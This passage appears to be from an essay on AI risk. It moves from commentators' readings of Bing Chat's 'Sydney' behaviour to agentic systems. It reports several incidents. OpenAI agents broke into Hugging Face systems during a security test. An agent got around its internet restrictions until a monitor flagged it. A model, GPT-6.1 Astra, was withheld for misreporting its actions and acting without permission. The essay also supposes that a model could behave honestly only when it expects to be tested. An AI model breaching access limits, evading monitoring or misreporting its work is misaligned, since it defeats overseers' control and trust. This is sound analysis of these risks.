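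In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Karnofsky thought Bing Chat was probably acting out a kind of story it had seen before. He expected Microsoft to fix the behavior easily, but warned that an easy fix "might even provide false reassurance". He was more disturbed that nobody could clearly explain the behavior, because companies were building ever more powerful models with little idea of what went on inside them.

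80,000 Hours' *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* similarly concluded that Bing probably had no goals in the relevant sense. It compared the launch to the release of a buggy video game. It argued that Bing revealed more about companies than about AI, because competition had led Microsoft to release a product before it was ready. It said companies would probably be more careful with more dangerous systems, but warned that they might build one without realizing it.

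Microsoft's quick containment fits all these readings, which is why people could draw such different lessons from it. One commenter in the same discussion argued that a "warning shot" is a conclusion rather than an observation, since people who already fear AI will see a warning in Bing's threats and others will see a minor bug that Microsoft patched. The discussion also quotes Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, who was sure that if AI ever learned to deceive people deliberately, there would be "plenty of time to stop it".

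The commenters noticed another way a fault can persist after a company withdraws the faulty model. Later models could find news stories and screenshots about Sydney in web searches or learn from them in training. About a year and a half later, one commenter reported similar personalities in Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. These reports are anecdotal, and the models could have developed the habits independently. Still, models could plausibly pick up a fault this way, and a company cannot prevent that by restoring an old version of its own model.

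### What changes when the system can act

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. A rollback doesn't undo what an agent has already done to other systems. If a faulty agent deletes a customer's records and copies a password, someone has to recover the records from a backup and change the password. Several organizations may have to do this work, and they first need to know what the agent did.

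Agents also make it harder to assume that a system has no lasting goals. An agent that works for days may keep its plan in a file. If engineers restore an earlier model but leave the file in place, that model may read the plan and continue it, so the goal can persist even after the weights are replaced.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while working on a cybersecurity test, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run ended about two and a half hours later. This response was far quicker than in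 most of the chatbot cases, but an agent that takes one action every ten seconds can take 900 in two and a half hours.

OpenAI found a different model's faults before release. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. It was also less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within the user's instructions. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

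This is better evidence that such failures can be corrected than a fast rollback is, because the public never received the faulty version. Unlike in April 2025, OpenAI's tests measured the faults, and the company acted on the results a day before its annual developer conference.

The same case also weakens the claim that only a system with lasting goals has a reason to hide a fault. If training rewards a model for appearing to finish a task, it can learn to report work it hasn't done, even if it has no goal beyond that task. OpenAI's tests caught Astra's misreporting, but they might not catch a model that was honest whenever it was likely to be in a test.

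Withholding a model from release also prevents only the harm it would cause after release. According to Mint, many of the publicly known security incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models the company had never planned to release. A release test could not have prevented those incidents, because the agents reached outside systems while OpenAI was still training or testing them.
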